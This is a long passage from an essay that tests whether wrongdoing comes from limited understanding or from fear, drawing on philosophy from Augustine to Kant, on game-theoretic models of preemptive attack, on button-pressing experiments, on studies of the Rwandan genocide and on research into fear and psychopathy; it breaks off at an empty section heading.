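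In Book XII of the *City of God*, reprinted as *Augustine on the Origin of Moral Evil*, Augustine imagines two men who are alike in body and mind. They see the same beautiful person and feel the same temptation, but only one gives in. The only difference Augustine can find is that one man was willing and the other was not. He concludes that an evil will has no "efficient" cause, meaning that nothing produces it, and has only a "deficient" cause, a falling away from a higher good. He compares looking for any other cause to trying to see darkness or hear silence. His answer is candid, but it doesn't explain why only one man gave in. If the two men are equally intelligent, the difference can't be due to intelligence.

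Augustine also reverses the causal order that the limitation and fear theses propose. In a later chapter of *The Enchiridion*, he writes that ignorance of duty and desire for harmful things followed the first evil. This ignorance and desire brought error and suffering, and fear is the mind's shrinking from error and suffering when it feels them coming. Ignorance and fear might still cause much later wrongdoing, but on this account they cannot explain how wrongdoing began.

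Aquinas considered a more extreme case, that of demons, who he believed were fallen angels and therefore pure intellects. In *Whether the demons' intellect is darkened by privation of the knowledge of all truth*, he says that the fall did not diminish their natural knowledge. They lost some of the knowledge that God gives as a favour, and all of the kind that produces love for God. This description is consistent even if demons don't exist, because a being can lack a good that it ought to have, such as love, and still have an excellent intellect.

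Aquinas's explanation of how the angels fell partly supports the view that evil depends on error. According to *Whether the evil of fault can be in the angels*, an adulterer sins in error because passion or habit makes something bad seem good to him. The angel had no passions to mislead him in this way. He wanted his own good, which was a good thing to want, but he didn't consider the rule he should have followed. Aquinas compares him to someone who prays but ignores the proper order of prayer. Church Life Journal's *Surnaturel* says that this preserves the principle that evil depends on error, since the angel failed to take into account something he should have. If so, a very powerful mind erred through inattention, much like a capable official who schedules trains without asking what they are for.

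In *Whether anyone sins through certain malice*, Aquinas lists three sources of human sin: ignorance, passion and a disordered will that loves a lesser good more than a greater one. A man with a disordered will can knowingly sacrifice his spiritual good for money, much as a patient knowingly sacrifices a limb to save his life. Aquinas allows that such a man doesn't know the money isn't worth the loss, but holds that he still knows he is doing evil. Aquinas calls this sinning through malice, a word he uses more broadly than this report does. He denies that anyone intends evil for its own sake.

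Privation theory even gives some reason to expect intelligent evildoers. Aquinas holds that evil can have effects only through some good joined to it. Brian Davies accepts, in *Reply to Mark Robson on Evil as Privation* (2013), that his view deprives evil of "causal muscle". A swindler's success would then come entirely from good things such as his memory, his charm and his skill with figures, and he would do less harm if he had fewer of them.

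### Leibniz's limits and Schelling's objection

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz connected evil with limitation more directly. In his *Theodicy* (1710), he distinguished metaphysical evil (mere imperfection), physical evil (suffering) and moral evil (sin). He traced sin to an imperfection that existed before anyone had sinned. He argued that every created being is limited in its essence, so it cannot know everything and can make mistakes.

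If God is involved in everything that happens, he seems to be the cause of evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* calls this the "holiness problem". Leibniz tried to solve it by imagining a river carrying boats with different loads. The current moves all the boats, but the heavily loaded ones move more slowly because of their own inertia. Leibniz argued that, in the same way, God gives creatures all their power and perfection, and their own limits account for whatever goes wrong.

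Samuel Newlands argues in *Leibniz on Privations, Limitations, and the Metaphysics of Evil* that Leibniz kept the traditional theory in name only. A person's inability to know everything is like their inability to run as fast as a deer, which Aquinas did not regard as an evil. *Leibniz's Metaphysical Evil Revisited* warns that many difficulties follow from reading Leibniz as saying that limitation is an evil and the source of all other evils. Original limitation explains at most how evil is possible. It cannot explain why some people do evil and others do not, because saints are limited too.

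Friedrich Schelling argued in his *Philosophical Investigations into the Essence of Human Freedom* (1809) that evil cannot be rooted in a lack, because human beings are the most perfect of all visible creatures and the only ones capable of evil. He added that in Christian tradition the devil was the least limited of creatures. Schelling also compared evil to disease, but differently from Augustine. He thought that a body becomes ill when a part that should serve the whole tries to live for itself, and that a person becomes evil when self-will tries to rule what it ought to serve. On this view, evil is a false kind of order that takes strength to impose.

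The objection works well against anyone who thinks that being more limited makes a creature worse. It does not refute Augustine, who had already noted in the *City of God* that nobody thinks other parts of the body are better than the eyes because those parts cannot go blind. A creature must be capable of justice to be unjust, just as it must be able to see before it can lose its sight. Augustine and Schelling can therefore agree that a being needs a fairly sophisticated mind to do evil. This minimum does not settle whether clever people do more evil than dull ones.

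### Spinoza on hatred, fear and understanding

Baruch Spinoza, a seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, made the best case for tracing evil to a lack of understanding. He had little use for privations. In a letter of 1665, he wrote that we call a blind man deprived of sight only because we compare him with other people or with his own past. Considering how things actually are, sight no more belongs to him than to a stone. But Spinoza's *Ethics*, published in 1677 and translated by R.H.M. Elwes, argues in Parts III and IV that people harm one another because they are confused:

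1. An inadequate idea is a partial or muddled one, such as a man's awareness that his colleague's promotion upsets him without any understanding of why. People are passive to the extent that they have inadequate ideas, because things outside them determine what they feel.
2. Such ideas produce passive emotions, including hatred and fear. Hatred is pain together with the idea of an external cause. Fear is an unsteady pain about something whose outcome is in doubt. People who hate someone try to remove or hurt that person.
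3. Passive emotions can set people against one another, but people who live by reason always agree in nature.
4. Everyone seeks their own advantage, and nothing is more useful to a human being than other human beings who live by reason.
5. The highest good is knowledge of God, which for Spinoza is the same as knowledge of nature. Everyone can have it at once.
6. People led by reason therefore want for others the good that they want for themselves, and want it more the better they know God (proposition 37 of Part IV).

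In Proposition 47, Spinoza adds that hope and fear cannot be good in themselves, since both involve pain and show a lack of knowledge. He still thought fear had its uses. He remarked that a crowd is terrifying when it is not afraid, so he did not expect frightened people to become kind just because someone reassured them, since they would also need to understand more.

The weak point is step 4, which gives a rational person a reason to care about people who are useful but none to care about anyone else. Spinoza accepted this in the case of animals. In his first note to proposition 37, he grants that animals have feelings but says that reason teaches people to unite with other people for their own advantage, not with creatures whose nature is different. He concludes that people may use animals as they please. By the same reasoning, a being that needed nothing from us, and whose nature differed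 from ours as much as ours differs from a cow's, could use us as it pleased.

Step 5 helps only a little. Such a being would not need to fight us for knowledge, since knowledge does not run out when others share it, but it might still want our land. In another proof of proposition 37, Spinoza argues that people love something more steadily when they see others love it too. This argument depends on our tendency to pick up the emotions of those we think are like us, so it also fails for a being who sees no likeness between itself and us. Proposition 37 is plausible for human beings who need one another, but it does not show that reason makes every intelligent being benevolent.

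Spinoza's idea of reason also differs from what intelligence tests measure. Clare Carlisle says in *Spinoza, part 7* that cleverness is at least as likely to divide people as to unite them, and that Spinoza had in mind a deeper wisdom that includes self-awareness.

### Kant's scoundrel and his devils

Immanuel Kant thought that people could fully understand their duty and still choose evil. In Part I of *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he says that everyone has two motives, self-love and respect for the moral law. Good people put the moral law first, while evil people do their duty only as far as self-love allows. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because cheating would drive customers away might behave impeccably all his life and still be putting self-love first.

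Kant denied that natural desires are to blame for evil, because people are not responsible for having them. He also denied that human reason could be so corrupt that it no longer recognised the moral law. In a footnote, he explained why evil is more than a lack of good. If good is *a*, a lack of good is 0 and the opposite of good is −*a*, just as indifference lies between pleasure and pain. The moral law always gives people some motive to obey it, so if they don't obey, something must be opposing that motive. Evil is therefore −*a*, and the opposing force is a choice the person has made.

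Kant called this evil "radical" because it lies at the root of a person's choices. He thought it was universal among human beings, so it is much broader than serious, culpable harm. It helps explain how a well-informed, self-controlled person could commit a murder, but not why so few people do. Kant's view doesn't rule out Grant's version of privation theory, since Grant could say that the shopkeeper's motives lack their proper order, though the shopkeeper would still know right from wrong.

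In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that people of ordinary intelligence can tell what duty requires without science or philosophy. He begins the book by warning that intelligence, wit and judgement can be extremely harmful in someone whose will is not good. He says that self-control and calm reflection can be harmful too, because a scoundrel's coolness makes him both more dangerous and more abominable.

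The cool scoundrel is a problem for Spinoza, who thought that people come into conflict because of their passions. Spinoza could answer that the scoundrel only looks calm. He says in the *Ethics* that greed and ambition are forms of madness, though people do not count them as diseases. Some swindlers probably are obsessed in this way. But if the only evidence of madness is the swindling, Spinoza is arguing in Wootton's circle. A swindler who sleeps well, understands his own motives and stops when the risk becomes too high does not seem to be ruled by any passion.

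In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant claims that even a nation of devils could organise a state, provided they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws to protect him but secretly hopes to exempt himself from them. A good constitution would set their selfish aims against one another, so that in public they behaved as if they had no bad intentions. The devils obey only out of self-interest, whereas some modern Kantians argue that reason commits every agent to morality itself. Intelligence makes these devils law-abiding without making them good, and only because they all need the protection of common laws to survive, so a devil strong enough to survive alone would have no reason to join.

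## Does fear make people cruel and domineering?

Spinoza considered fear one confused emotion among many. Other writers have called it the main cause of cruelty, or of the desire to control other people. These are separate claims, because a frightened man might lash out at a stranger he has no wish to rule. A fearless king might also want to rule everyone.

### Fear, honour and interest

The historian Thucydides was an Athenian general in the war between Athens and Sparta that began in 431 BC. He thought that "the growth of Athenian power and the fear which this caused in Sparta" had made the war inevitable. He also reports a speech in which Athenian envoys say their city acquired an empire, and won't give it up, because of fear, honour and interest.

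One of his stories is an almost pure case of cruelty caused by fear. The Spartans lived off the labour of the helots, a people they had reduced to serfdom. During the war, they invited the helots to pick out the men who had fought best for Sparta, and promised to free them. The helots chose about two thousand, who put on garlands and went round the temples to celebrate. The Spartans then secretly killed them, because they thought the most spirited helots would be the first to rebel.

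But fear doesn't explain why the Spartans had helots in the first place. The Athenian leader Pericles described the same problem when he said in a speech that his city's empire was like a tyranny, which it may have been wrong to take but was dangerous to let go. People can seize control of others for profit and become afraid of them afterwards.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes gives a similar list of three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence (distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory over trifles such as a smile or a different opinion. So Hobbes treats fear as only one of three causes of violence.

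Hobbes's argument about distrust begins with equality. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others, so without a government nobody is safe. The most reasonable protection is what he calls "anticipation", mastering as many people as possible, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. This explains how people could dominate others without enjoying it. But Hobbes adds that some people do enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Because of them, people who would happily live within modest limits have to expand too, or they won't survive for long.

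Hobbes also puts fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace, and he thinks people need a power strong enough to keep them all in awe. So fear of a neighbour may start a fight that fear of a ruler would have prevented. He also says that people should be allowed to dominate others to preserve themselves. If that is right, some of the harm that fear causes is justified and so isn't evil, unlike the killing of the helots.

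### Is fear behind the other motives?

Some later writers gave fear a larger role. Bertrand Russell called it the parent of cruelty in a 1927 lecture, "Why I Am Not a Christian". In a 1943 essay, "An Outline of Intellectual Rubbish", he said more cautiously that it was one of the main sources of cruelty. He argued that collective fear makes people ferocious towards anyone outside their own herd, citing the French Revolution, when dread of foreign armies led to the Terror. The example only partly supports him, because executions in Paris peaked in June and July 1794, when the French armies were winning.

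The Burmese politician Aung San Suu Kyi went further in "Freedom from Fear", an essay published in 1991 while the country's military rulers held her under house arrest. "It is not power that corrupts but fear," she wrote. She argued that fear of losing power corrupts rulers, and that fear of what rulers can do to them corrupts their subjects. Burmese tradition lists four kinds of corruption, which come from desire, ill will, ignorance and fear, and she said that fear is often at the root of the other three. On her view, some of the ignorance that causes wrongdoing according to the limitation thesis would itself come from fear.

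Her own later career is hard to explain with this theory. She led Myanmar's civilian government from 2016. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. She didn't control the army, but in 2019 she went to the International Court of Justice to defend her country against a charge of genocide. Perhaps she was afraid of the generals, who overthrew her in 2021. She might also have been ambitious, or loyal to the army her father had founded, or have shared the prejudices of the Buddhist majority. If fear also lies behind ambition, loyalty and prejudice, her theory fits all of these explanations, which is the fault Popper found in Adler's theory.

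Martha Nussbaum's *The Monarchy of Fear* (2018) offers a more specific explanation of why frightened people might want to control others. A baby is helpless and can get food and comfort only by making others serve it, so its first response to fear is to give orders, like a tiny monarch. Nussbaum thinks that adults who feel helpless can fall back into this pattern, and that fear then turns their anger, disgust and envy against convenient groups, such as immigrants. Her evidence from psychoanalysis, philosophy and history makes the account plausible but does not test it. Unlike babies, adults don't need to command others to survive, so those who do may simply enjoy being served rather than be acting out of fear.

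### When attack looks like the best defence

Two people who both want peace can still end up fighting, and a simple game shows how. Each player has to choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to strike or hold. The numbers show how good each result is for you:

| | The other holds | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold** | 4 | 0 |
| **You strike** | 3 | 1 |

The best result for both players is that nobody strikes. Striking someone who was going to hold brings you 3, which is less than the 4 you would have had anyway, so neither player has anything to gain from aggression. But the worst result is to be struck while holding. If *p* is the chance that the other player strikes, your average results are:

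Hold: 4 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 4 − 4*p*

Strike: 3 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 3 − 2*p*

Striking is better when 3 − 2*p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, or when *p* is more than one half. The other player makes the same calculation about you. If each of you thinks the other will probably strike, you will both strike, and both predictions will be correct.

Greater intelligence wouldn't solve this problem. The players should hold if both expect peace and strike if both expect an attack. A more intelligent player would calculate the threshold faster, but would still need to know what the other player was going to do, which depends on what the other player expects of him.

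The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem famous during the Cold War. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could come to harm by following the logic of their own expectations. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may want only to leave, and the householder may want to let him. But the burglar may fire first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot.

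When Schelling first modelled the problem, he found that these suspicions didn't reinforce each other and turn a small risk into a large one, though it seems natural that they would. He gave each player a known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. With the payoffs he chose, a 20 per cent chance on each side changed nothing, because both players still did better by not attacking. Once either player's chance passed 50 per cent, both attacked at once.

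### One aggressor in a hundred

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed that a small risk can grow when neither side knows how aggressive the other is. In *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), they set out a simpler version with separate terms for greed (what a surprise attacker gains) and fear (what someone loses by being caught unprepared).

Suppose the gain is 1 and the loss is 101. Leaders also differ in how much they would dislike attacking, because of the expense or their consciences. This dislike is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and no leader can see another's.

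1. Leaders whose cost is below 1 attack whatever they expect the other side to do. Only one leader in 100 is like this.
2. A leader whose cost is 1.5 would prefer peace. But if he holds, he has a 1 per cent chance of losing 101, which is an average loss of 1.01. If he attacks, he pays 1.5 and has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1, which is an average loss of only 0.51. He therefore attacks, and so does everyone else whose cost is below 2.
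3. Now two leaders in 100 attack, which is enough to make everyone with a cost below 3 attack as well.
4. The process continues until every leader attacks, including those who hate the idea most.

If being caught unprepared cost 51 instead of 101, the process would stop when only two leaders in 100 attacked.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, people attack because they understand the situation perfectly, whereas the political scientist Robert Jervis thought that spirals like this happen partly because the people in them don't understand them. The usual argument that rational parties would always negotiate instead of fighting a wasteful war assumes that they have complete information (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013, *Bargaining and War*).

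Changing what people know or what they stand to lose does help. Schelling compares the players to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because neither can relax until both are safe. Similarly, a country can sometimes protect itself by visibly reducing its ability to launch a surprise attack.

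Talking can help too, even though anyone can lie. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, fairly tough leaders, who mainly want to match whatever the other side does, say they are hawks. Everyone else says "dove", including the truly aggressive leaders, who hope to catch somebody off guard. Two hawks can then trust each other, because a truly aggressive leader would have said "dove". A hawk and a dove fight, but when two doves meet, the peaceable ones hold back and accept a small risk that the other is truly aggressive. If truly aggressive leaders are rare enough, the chance of conflict falls from certainty to almost zero.

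But the aggressive leaders in this model aren't afraid. In 1935, Hitler signed an agreement to keep the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's. Baliga and Sjöström call this an "insincere dovish strategy", since he did not intend to respect the treaties he signed. Fear may explain why peaceful countries rearm against a neighbour like him, but it doesn't explain the neighbour's aims.

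### What the button-pushers were afraid of

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) tested whether fear leads people to attack first. They gave two players 1,500 yen and a button each. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, made the other player lose 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed for 60 seconds, both kept all their money. About half the players pressed. In another version, only one player had a working button and so had nothing to fear from the other. Only 1 in 26 of those players pressed it.

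The sample was small, but the comparison is a good one because removing the danger stopped nearly all the attacks, even though players could have acted on spite just as easily in the one-sided version. Dora Simunovic's own summary, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, says that players had no reasonable expectation that the other would want to attack. In hindsight, though, the fear was justified. If both players are equally fast, pressing is the better choice whenever the other player has more than about an 18 per cent chance of pressing, and the real figure was near 50 per cent.

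In a later experiment, reported in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) gave 176 Japanese students 1,000 yen each and halved the damage to 500 yen. This time 19 per cent pressed. Pressing would have paid only if more than a third of the other players were going to press, so at that rate it was a mistake. Of the 34 students who pressed, 17 said they would have been happier if neither player had, and only 5 preferred to win. Those who pressed had also worried more about the other player being faster (d of about 1.0). They reported more anxiety too, but that gap was only half as large, which suggests that the "fear" in this game is mostly an expectation of attack and only partly an emotion.

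In the 2013 experiment, players attacked members of another group about as often as members of their own (32 and 29 per cent), and the 2017 experiment found no difference. But the researchers had formed these groups on trivial grounds, in 2017 by asking students whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. In other research, where the groups were rival countries with real histories, Japanese players attacked Americans and Chinese more often than fellow Japanese.

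Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, predicted that people would attack most when they faced a group, because a group should be more frightening than one person. But about 40 per cent of individuals attacked another individual, and a similar share attacked a group of three. Groups of three attacked a lone opponent about twice as often. The researchers suggest that the groups were still acting from fear, either because a group had more to lose in total or because it wrongly expected the lone player to panic. That may be true, but bullying explains the result at least as well.

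In the first experiment in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, Song (2023) found that a threat made people feel intense fear but didn't change how often they attacked. In two further experiments, where the groups had leaders or could punish people, those facing a threat did tend to attack.

Frightened people can also protect themselves without hurting anyone. Kashihara and Shimizu (2024) gave 1,153 Japanese participants a third option, a shield that cost the same as an attack. They also removed the advantage of striking first, so attacking no longer protected anyone. Between 42 and 48 per cent chose the shield, and about 13 per cent attacked anyway. Some attackers may have misunderstood the game, or not cared about the outcome because their whole stake was worth only 100 yen. But fear is a poor explanation for the rest, because the shield would have protected them for the same price.

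In experiments published in 2016, Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues separated attack from defence in another way. In 92 contests, three people who could only attack faced three who could only defend. Everyone could spend money on fighting, and if the attackers spent more in total, they took whatever the defenders had left. Defenders spent more, coordinated better and survived about 70 per cent of attacks. This suggests that fear is the stronger motive. But the attackers attacked even though they had nothing to fear from the defenders, who couldn't take their money. The defenders, who were in danger, used their money only to protect themselves.

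### Do reminders of death make people aggressive?

The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed terror management theory in the 1980s from the idea that people cling to their culture's beliefs to cope with knowing that they will die. If so, reminding people of death should make them hostile to anyone who threatens those beliefs.

Holly McGregor and colleagues tested whether fear of death makes people cruel in 1998. They asked some students to write about their own deaths and others about something else. Each student then chose how much very hot sauce another person would have to eat. Students who had written about death gave out especially large amounts, but only when the other person had insulted their political views. So even in the original result, fear of death made people crueller only to their opponents.

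The evidence for the theory looks weaker than it once did. In 2010, Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found an average correlation of about 0.35 between reminders of death and the predicted effects, most of which were changes in attitude rather than aggression. Many Labs 4, a project that reported its full results in 2022, then repeated a classic experiment in 17 laboratories with about 1,550 participants. In the original experiment, thinking about death strengthened Americans' preference for people who praised the United States over people who criticised it. The new experiments found no such effect, even in laboratories advised by the original researchers. Supporters of the theory replied that many laboratories had used smaller samples than the plan required.

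Many Labs 4 didn't test the hot sauce experiment, so that result may still be right. But the experiment was small and belongs to a research programme whose best-known effect failed a large test, so it would be unwise to rely on it. The button experiments are better evidence for the fear thesis, and they concern a much more ordinary fear, that somebody else is about to attack.

### Why people joined the killing in Rwanda

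Experiments with small sums of money can't show whether fear makes people commit murder. The political scientist Scott Straus studied people who killed in the Rwandan genocide. In 1994, after the Rwandan president's plane was shot down, Hutu extremists took over the government and organised the killing of at least half a million Tutsis in about a hundred days, while losing a civil war against a Tutsi-led rebel army. For *The Order of Genocide* (2006), Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators in prisons across the country. He chose them at random from prisoners who had confessed and been sentenced, who he thought had less reason to lie.

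The reason prisoners gave most often for joining in was pressure from other Hutus. Bands of men went from house to house collecting recruits, and many prisoners said they had expected a fine, a beating or death if they refused. The second most common reason was the war. Prisoners said they had been afraid of the rebels or angry about the president's death, and had believed local Tutsis were helping the enemy. Few said they had joined in because of long-standing hatred of Tutsis, and most described good relations with their Tutsi neighbours before the war.

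Prisoners have an obvious motive for saying that somebody forced them. The government offered shorter sentences to people who confessed, and fear makes a better impression than greed as a reason for killing. Straus interviewed them about eight years after the killings and chose prisoners who had confessed, which left out those who had fled or still denied everything. He also studied several communities in detail, so he could check some of what the prisoners told him. Their accounts are credible evidence about many ordinary participants, but much weaker evidence about the organisers and the most enthusiastic killers.

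Even if every prisoner told the truth, they were describing two different fears. The first, fear of the rebels, resembles the fear in Schelling's example. But the rebels were an army, and most of the victims were unarmed civilians, including small children. A man had to believe that all Tutsis were a single enemy before he could see a child as a danger. The second was fear of other Hutus, which could drive a man to kill a neighbour he wasn't afraid of in order to avoid a beating.

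Propagandists also created some of the fear deliberately. The historian Alison Des Forges described a propaganda document, found in Rwanda, that recommended accusing enemies of whatever one's own side was planning to do. Extremist radio stations and newspapers told Hutus that Tutsis were preparing to exterminate them. Baliga and Sjöström show how a third party who wants a conflict can set off a spiral of fear between people who don't. The followers may really be frightened, while the person frightening them is pursuing power.

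### Defence and predation

Fear best explains harm when people believe somebody is about to hurt them, see attacking as their best protection, and would stop if the danger went away. This description fits the button-pushers and probably many arms races. Fear is especially useful for explaining collective violence. A crowd or a government can spread a rumour of attack, and people who don't believe it may still join the violence because they fear those who do. Fear can also make existing domination more brutal, as it did in Sparta.

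Fear is a poor explanation for predatory harm. A swindler chooses lonely pensioners because they are unlikely to fight back. A torturer is in no danger from a victim tied to a chair. Some of these people may have a deeper fear, such as of poverty or insignificance, but their cruelty alone isn't evidence of that.

People who attack out of fear should calm down when they feel safe, but predators become more dangerous, because fear of getting caught helped restrain them. If that is right, people who feel unusually little fear, as many psychopaths seem to, should be among the worst predators.

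## What happens when fear is missing?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have been testing the idea that psychopaths do harm partly because the prospect of punishment doesn't frighten them, known as the low-fear account of psychopathy. If fear were the root of evil, people who feel very little of it should instead be unusually gentle.

The American psychologist David Lykken ran the first experiments in 1957. In one, a buzzer warned people that an electric shock was coming. People sweat slightly when they are anxious, which makes their skin conduct electricity better, and most soon start to sweat at the buzzer alone. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* recounts that psychopaths reacted less. In another experiment, Lykken asked people to learn a "mental maze" by pressing the right one of four levers at each of 20 steps. One of the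 wrong levers at each step gave a shock. The psychopaths learned the route as well as anyone else but were worse at avoiding the shocks.

So they had trouble specifically with learning to hold back from things that had hurt them, and even this depended on the punishment. Arnett and Smith (1992) describe a 1970 version of the task in which pressing a wrong lever could bring a shock, a remark of "wrong" from the experimenter or a loss of money. Psychopaths with low anxiety sweated less than other people before a possible shock or rebuke, and learned less from these punishments. They did as well as the others when they stood to lose money.

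Something other than low fear may explain these results. Psychopaths might find rewards so attractive, or be so bad at interrupting what they are doing, that they don't stop to think about the penalty. When Arnett and Smith (1997) compared several theories, the results of their first experiment fitted these two explanations best, but those of their second didn't clearly support any of the theories.

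### Three-year-olds in Mauritius

Years of crime and punishment might make people harder to frighten, so studies of adult prisoners can't show that low fear came first. Gao, Raine and colleagues (2010), in *Association of Poor Childhood Fear Conditioning and Adult Crime*, avoided this problem by using measurements from early childhood. The study followed 1,795 children from two towns in Mauritius. At age three, each child heard a high tone that usually came before an unpleasant noise, a recording of metal objects jangling in a tin can. A low tone never came before the noise. A child who had learned to fear the high tone would sweat more at that tone than at the low one.

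Twenty years later, the researchers found that 137 of the children had been convicted of property, drug, violent or serious driving offences. They matched each offender with two people of the same age, sex and ethnic group who had grown up in similar hardship. At age three, the 274 people in the comparison group had sweated more at the high tone than at the other (d = 0.35), while the future offenders had reacted about equally to both (d = −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero).

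This is close to the kind of evidence needed to support the limitation thesis, because the researchers measured a specific shortfall long before the convictions. But their statistics imply a small gap between the two groups, only about 0.22 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 59 per cent of the offenders fell below the comparison group's average, compared with the 50 per cent expected if there were no difference. A gap at least this large would turn up by luck in about one in 30 studies.

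In an editorial, *Born to Be Criminal?* (2010), the psychiatrist Philipp Sterzer also pointed out that the matching did not account for nutrition, parenting style or the mother's stress, any of which could affect both fear and later behaviour. He warned that the test could not predict what a particular child would do. The study also grouped drug and driving offences with violence, so its findings apply more to lawbreaking in general than to evil.

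### Slow hearts in Sweden

*Resting heart rate and violent criminality* (Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues, 2015) is a much larger study that looked specifically at violence. It followed 710,264 Swedish men for up to 35 years after they had their heart rates measured at about 18, during compulsory military testing. Some researchers treat a slow heart rate as a sign of low fear, because a medical examination is mildly stressful and a nervous person's heart beats faster. During the follow-up, 40,093 of the men were convicted of a violent crime.

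Each year, about 34 in every 10,000 men with the slowest heart rates (60 beats a minute or fewer) received their first violent conviction after the test, compared with 27 in 10,000 of those with the fastest (83 or more). After adjusting for birth year, the risk was 24 per cent higher for the men with the slowest heart rates. The difference rose to 39 per cent when the researchers also adjusted for body size, blood pressure, intelligence, psychiatric illness and social class, and to 49 per cent when they added physical fitness. These adjustments probably strengthened the link because men with slow heart rates had fewer psychiatric disorders and came from slightly better-off families, so they should have been less violent than average.

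Men with slow heart rates did no worse on the army's intelligence test. They averaged 5.3 on a nine-point scale, and the men with the fastest heart rates averaged 5.2.

A slow heart may not indicate low fear either. It could be a sign of low arousal, which some people may find unpleasant and try to relieve by looking for excitement. Latvala and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations. Men with slow hearts were also 39 per cent more likely to need treatment for an accident and 39 per cent more likely to be injured in an assault, which suggests a taste for risk more than for cruelty. A slow heart did not predict sexual crimes in men with no other violent convictions. Latvala and colleagues also cite a twin study which found that some of the same genes influence heart rate and antisocial behaviour in children, so a slow heart may accompany violence without causing it.

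The link between low resting heart rate and violence also appears elsewhere. Murray, Hallal and colleagues found it in a Brazilian city (*Low resting heart rate is associated with violence in late adolescence*, 2016), and *Lower autonomic arousal as a risk factor for criminal offending* reports a 35 per cent higher risk of any conviction among Swedish female conscripts with low resting heart rates. But the link is useless for judging individuals, because about 94 per cent of the Swedish men with the lowest resting heart rates had no violent conviction during the follow-up.

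### Recognising fear in other people

Fear of punishment can't be the only reason people don't hurt each other, because most people wouldn't torture a stranger even if they were certain to get away with it. In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair proposed that seeing other people's distress normally inhibits violence. Many animals stop attacking when their opponent shows submission, and Blair thought that sad or frightened faces have a similar effect on humans. A boy who hits his sister sees her terror and feels bad. After a few times, even the thought of hitting her makes him uneasy. If he hardly reacts to her terror, he never acquires that unease, and may learn that hitting her is a good way to get her toys.

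This could also explain why people who rarely feel fear might be callous. People seem to understand facial expressions partly by simulating them, so someone who has rarely felt fear might not recognise it in another person's face. In 2008, Blair and the psychologist Abigail Marsh combined earlier studies and found that antisocial people were worse than others at recognising sadness and especially fear. But according to *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, they found no difference between psychopaths and other antisocial people, which is a problem for a theory meant to explain psychopathy. A later meta-analysis found that psychopaths were slightly worse at recognising happiness too.

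*Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear* got a clearer result by measuring different parts of psychopathy separately. Among offenders, those with more callous traits were worse at recognising fear but no worse at recognising other expressions. But people who recognised fear badly were no less anxious than others. Anxiety isn't quite the same as fear, but this result counts against the idea that callous people miss other people's fear because they feel little fear themselves.

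Marsh also studied people at the other extreme, who had given one of their kidneys to a stranger. In 2014, she and her colleagues scanned the brains of 19 donors and 20 other people. The donors had a larger right amygdala, a part of the brain that helps detect threats. *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that they also responded more strongly to frightened faces. In another experiment, donors and other people were scanned while they waited for pain themselves or watched a stranger wait for it. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* found that the donors' brain activity in the two situations was more alike than other people's. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 donors with 58 other people and found that the donors cared more about preventing harm, but no more about other moral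 concerns such as loyalty.

These studies are small and can't show whether sensitivity to fear made anyone donate a kidney. Still, the donors are unusually responsive to fear in others and unusually kind, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear makes people cruel. Being moved by someone else's fear is different from being afraid, and the donors weren't especially timid, since they chose to have an operation they didn't need.

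### Do psychopaths feel afraid?

Reacting to a threat is also different from feeling afraid. A pedestrian may jump out of the way of a car before she feels anything, and a nervous flyer may be terrified when nothing is wrong. Most experiments on psychopaths measure sweat, startle reflexes or brain activity, and researchers have often called all of these "fear". A meta-analysis that separated threat responses from feelings of fear found good evidence that psychopaths are worse at detecting and responding to threats, but much weaker evidence that they feel less afraid.

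Brain scans don't settle the matter. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* describes an analysis of 91 scanning studies in which the amygdala was very active when people looked at signs of fear, but was not especially active when they felt afraid. An unresponsive amygdala might therefore mean that someone notices less fear, not that he feels less. (Critics say that many of the pictures in those studies, such as lava covering a road, were unpleasant but not really frightening.)

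Some researchers think the main problem is attention. A burglar concentrating on a safe may not notice the alarm, though it would frighten him if he did. Others suggest that people with psychopathic traits enjoy being frightened, and *The joy of being frightened* found some support for this in an online sample of 353 people from the general population.

All these explanations except the last are versions of the limitation thesis, because enjoying danger isn't obviously a lack of anything. But none of them requires low intelligence. Someone who learns a maze as quickly as anyone else, but is unmoved by the shocks or by another person's terror, is deficient in feeling or attention rather than intellect.

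### Hot and cold aggression

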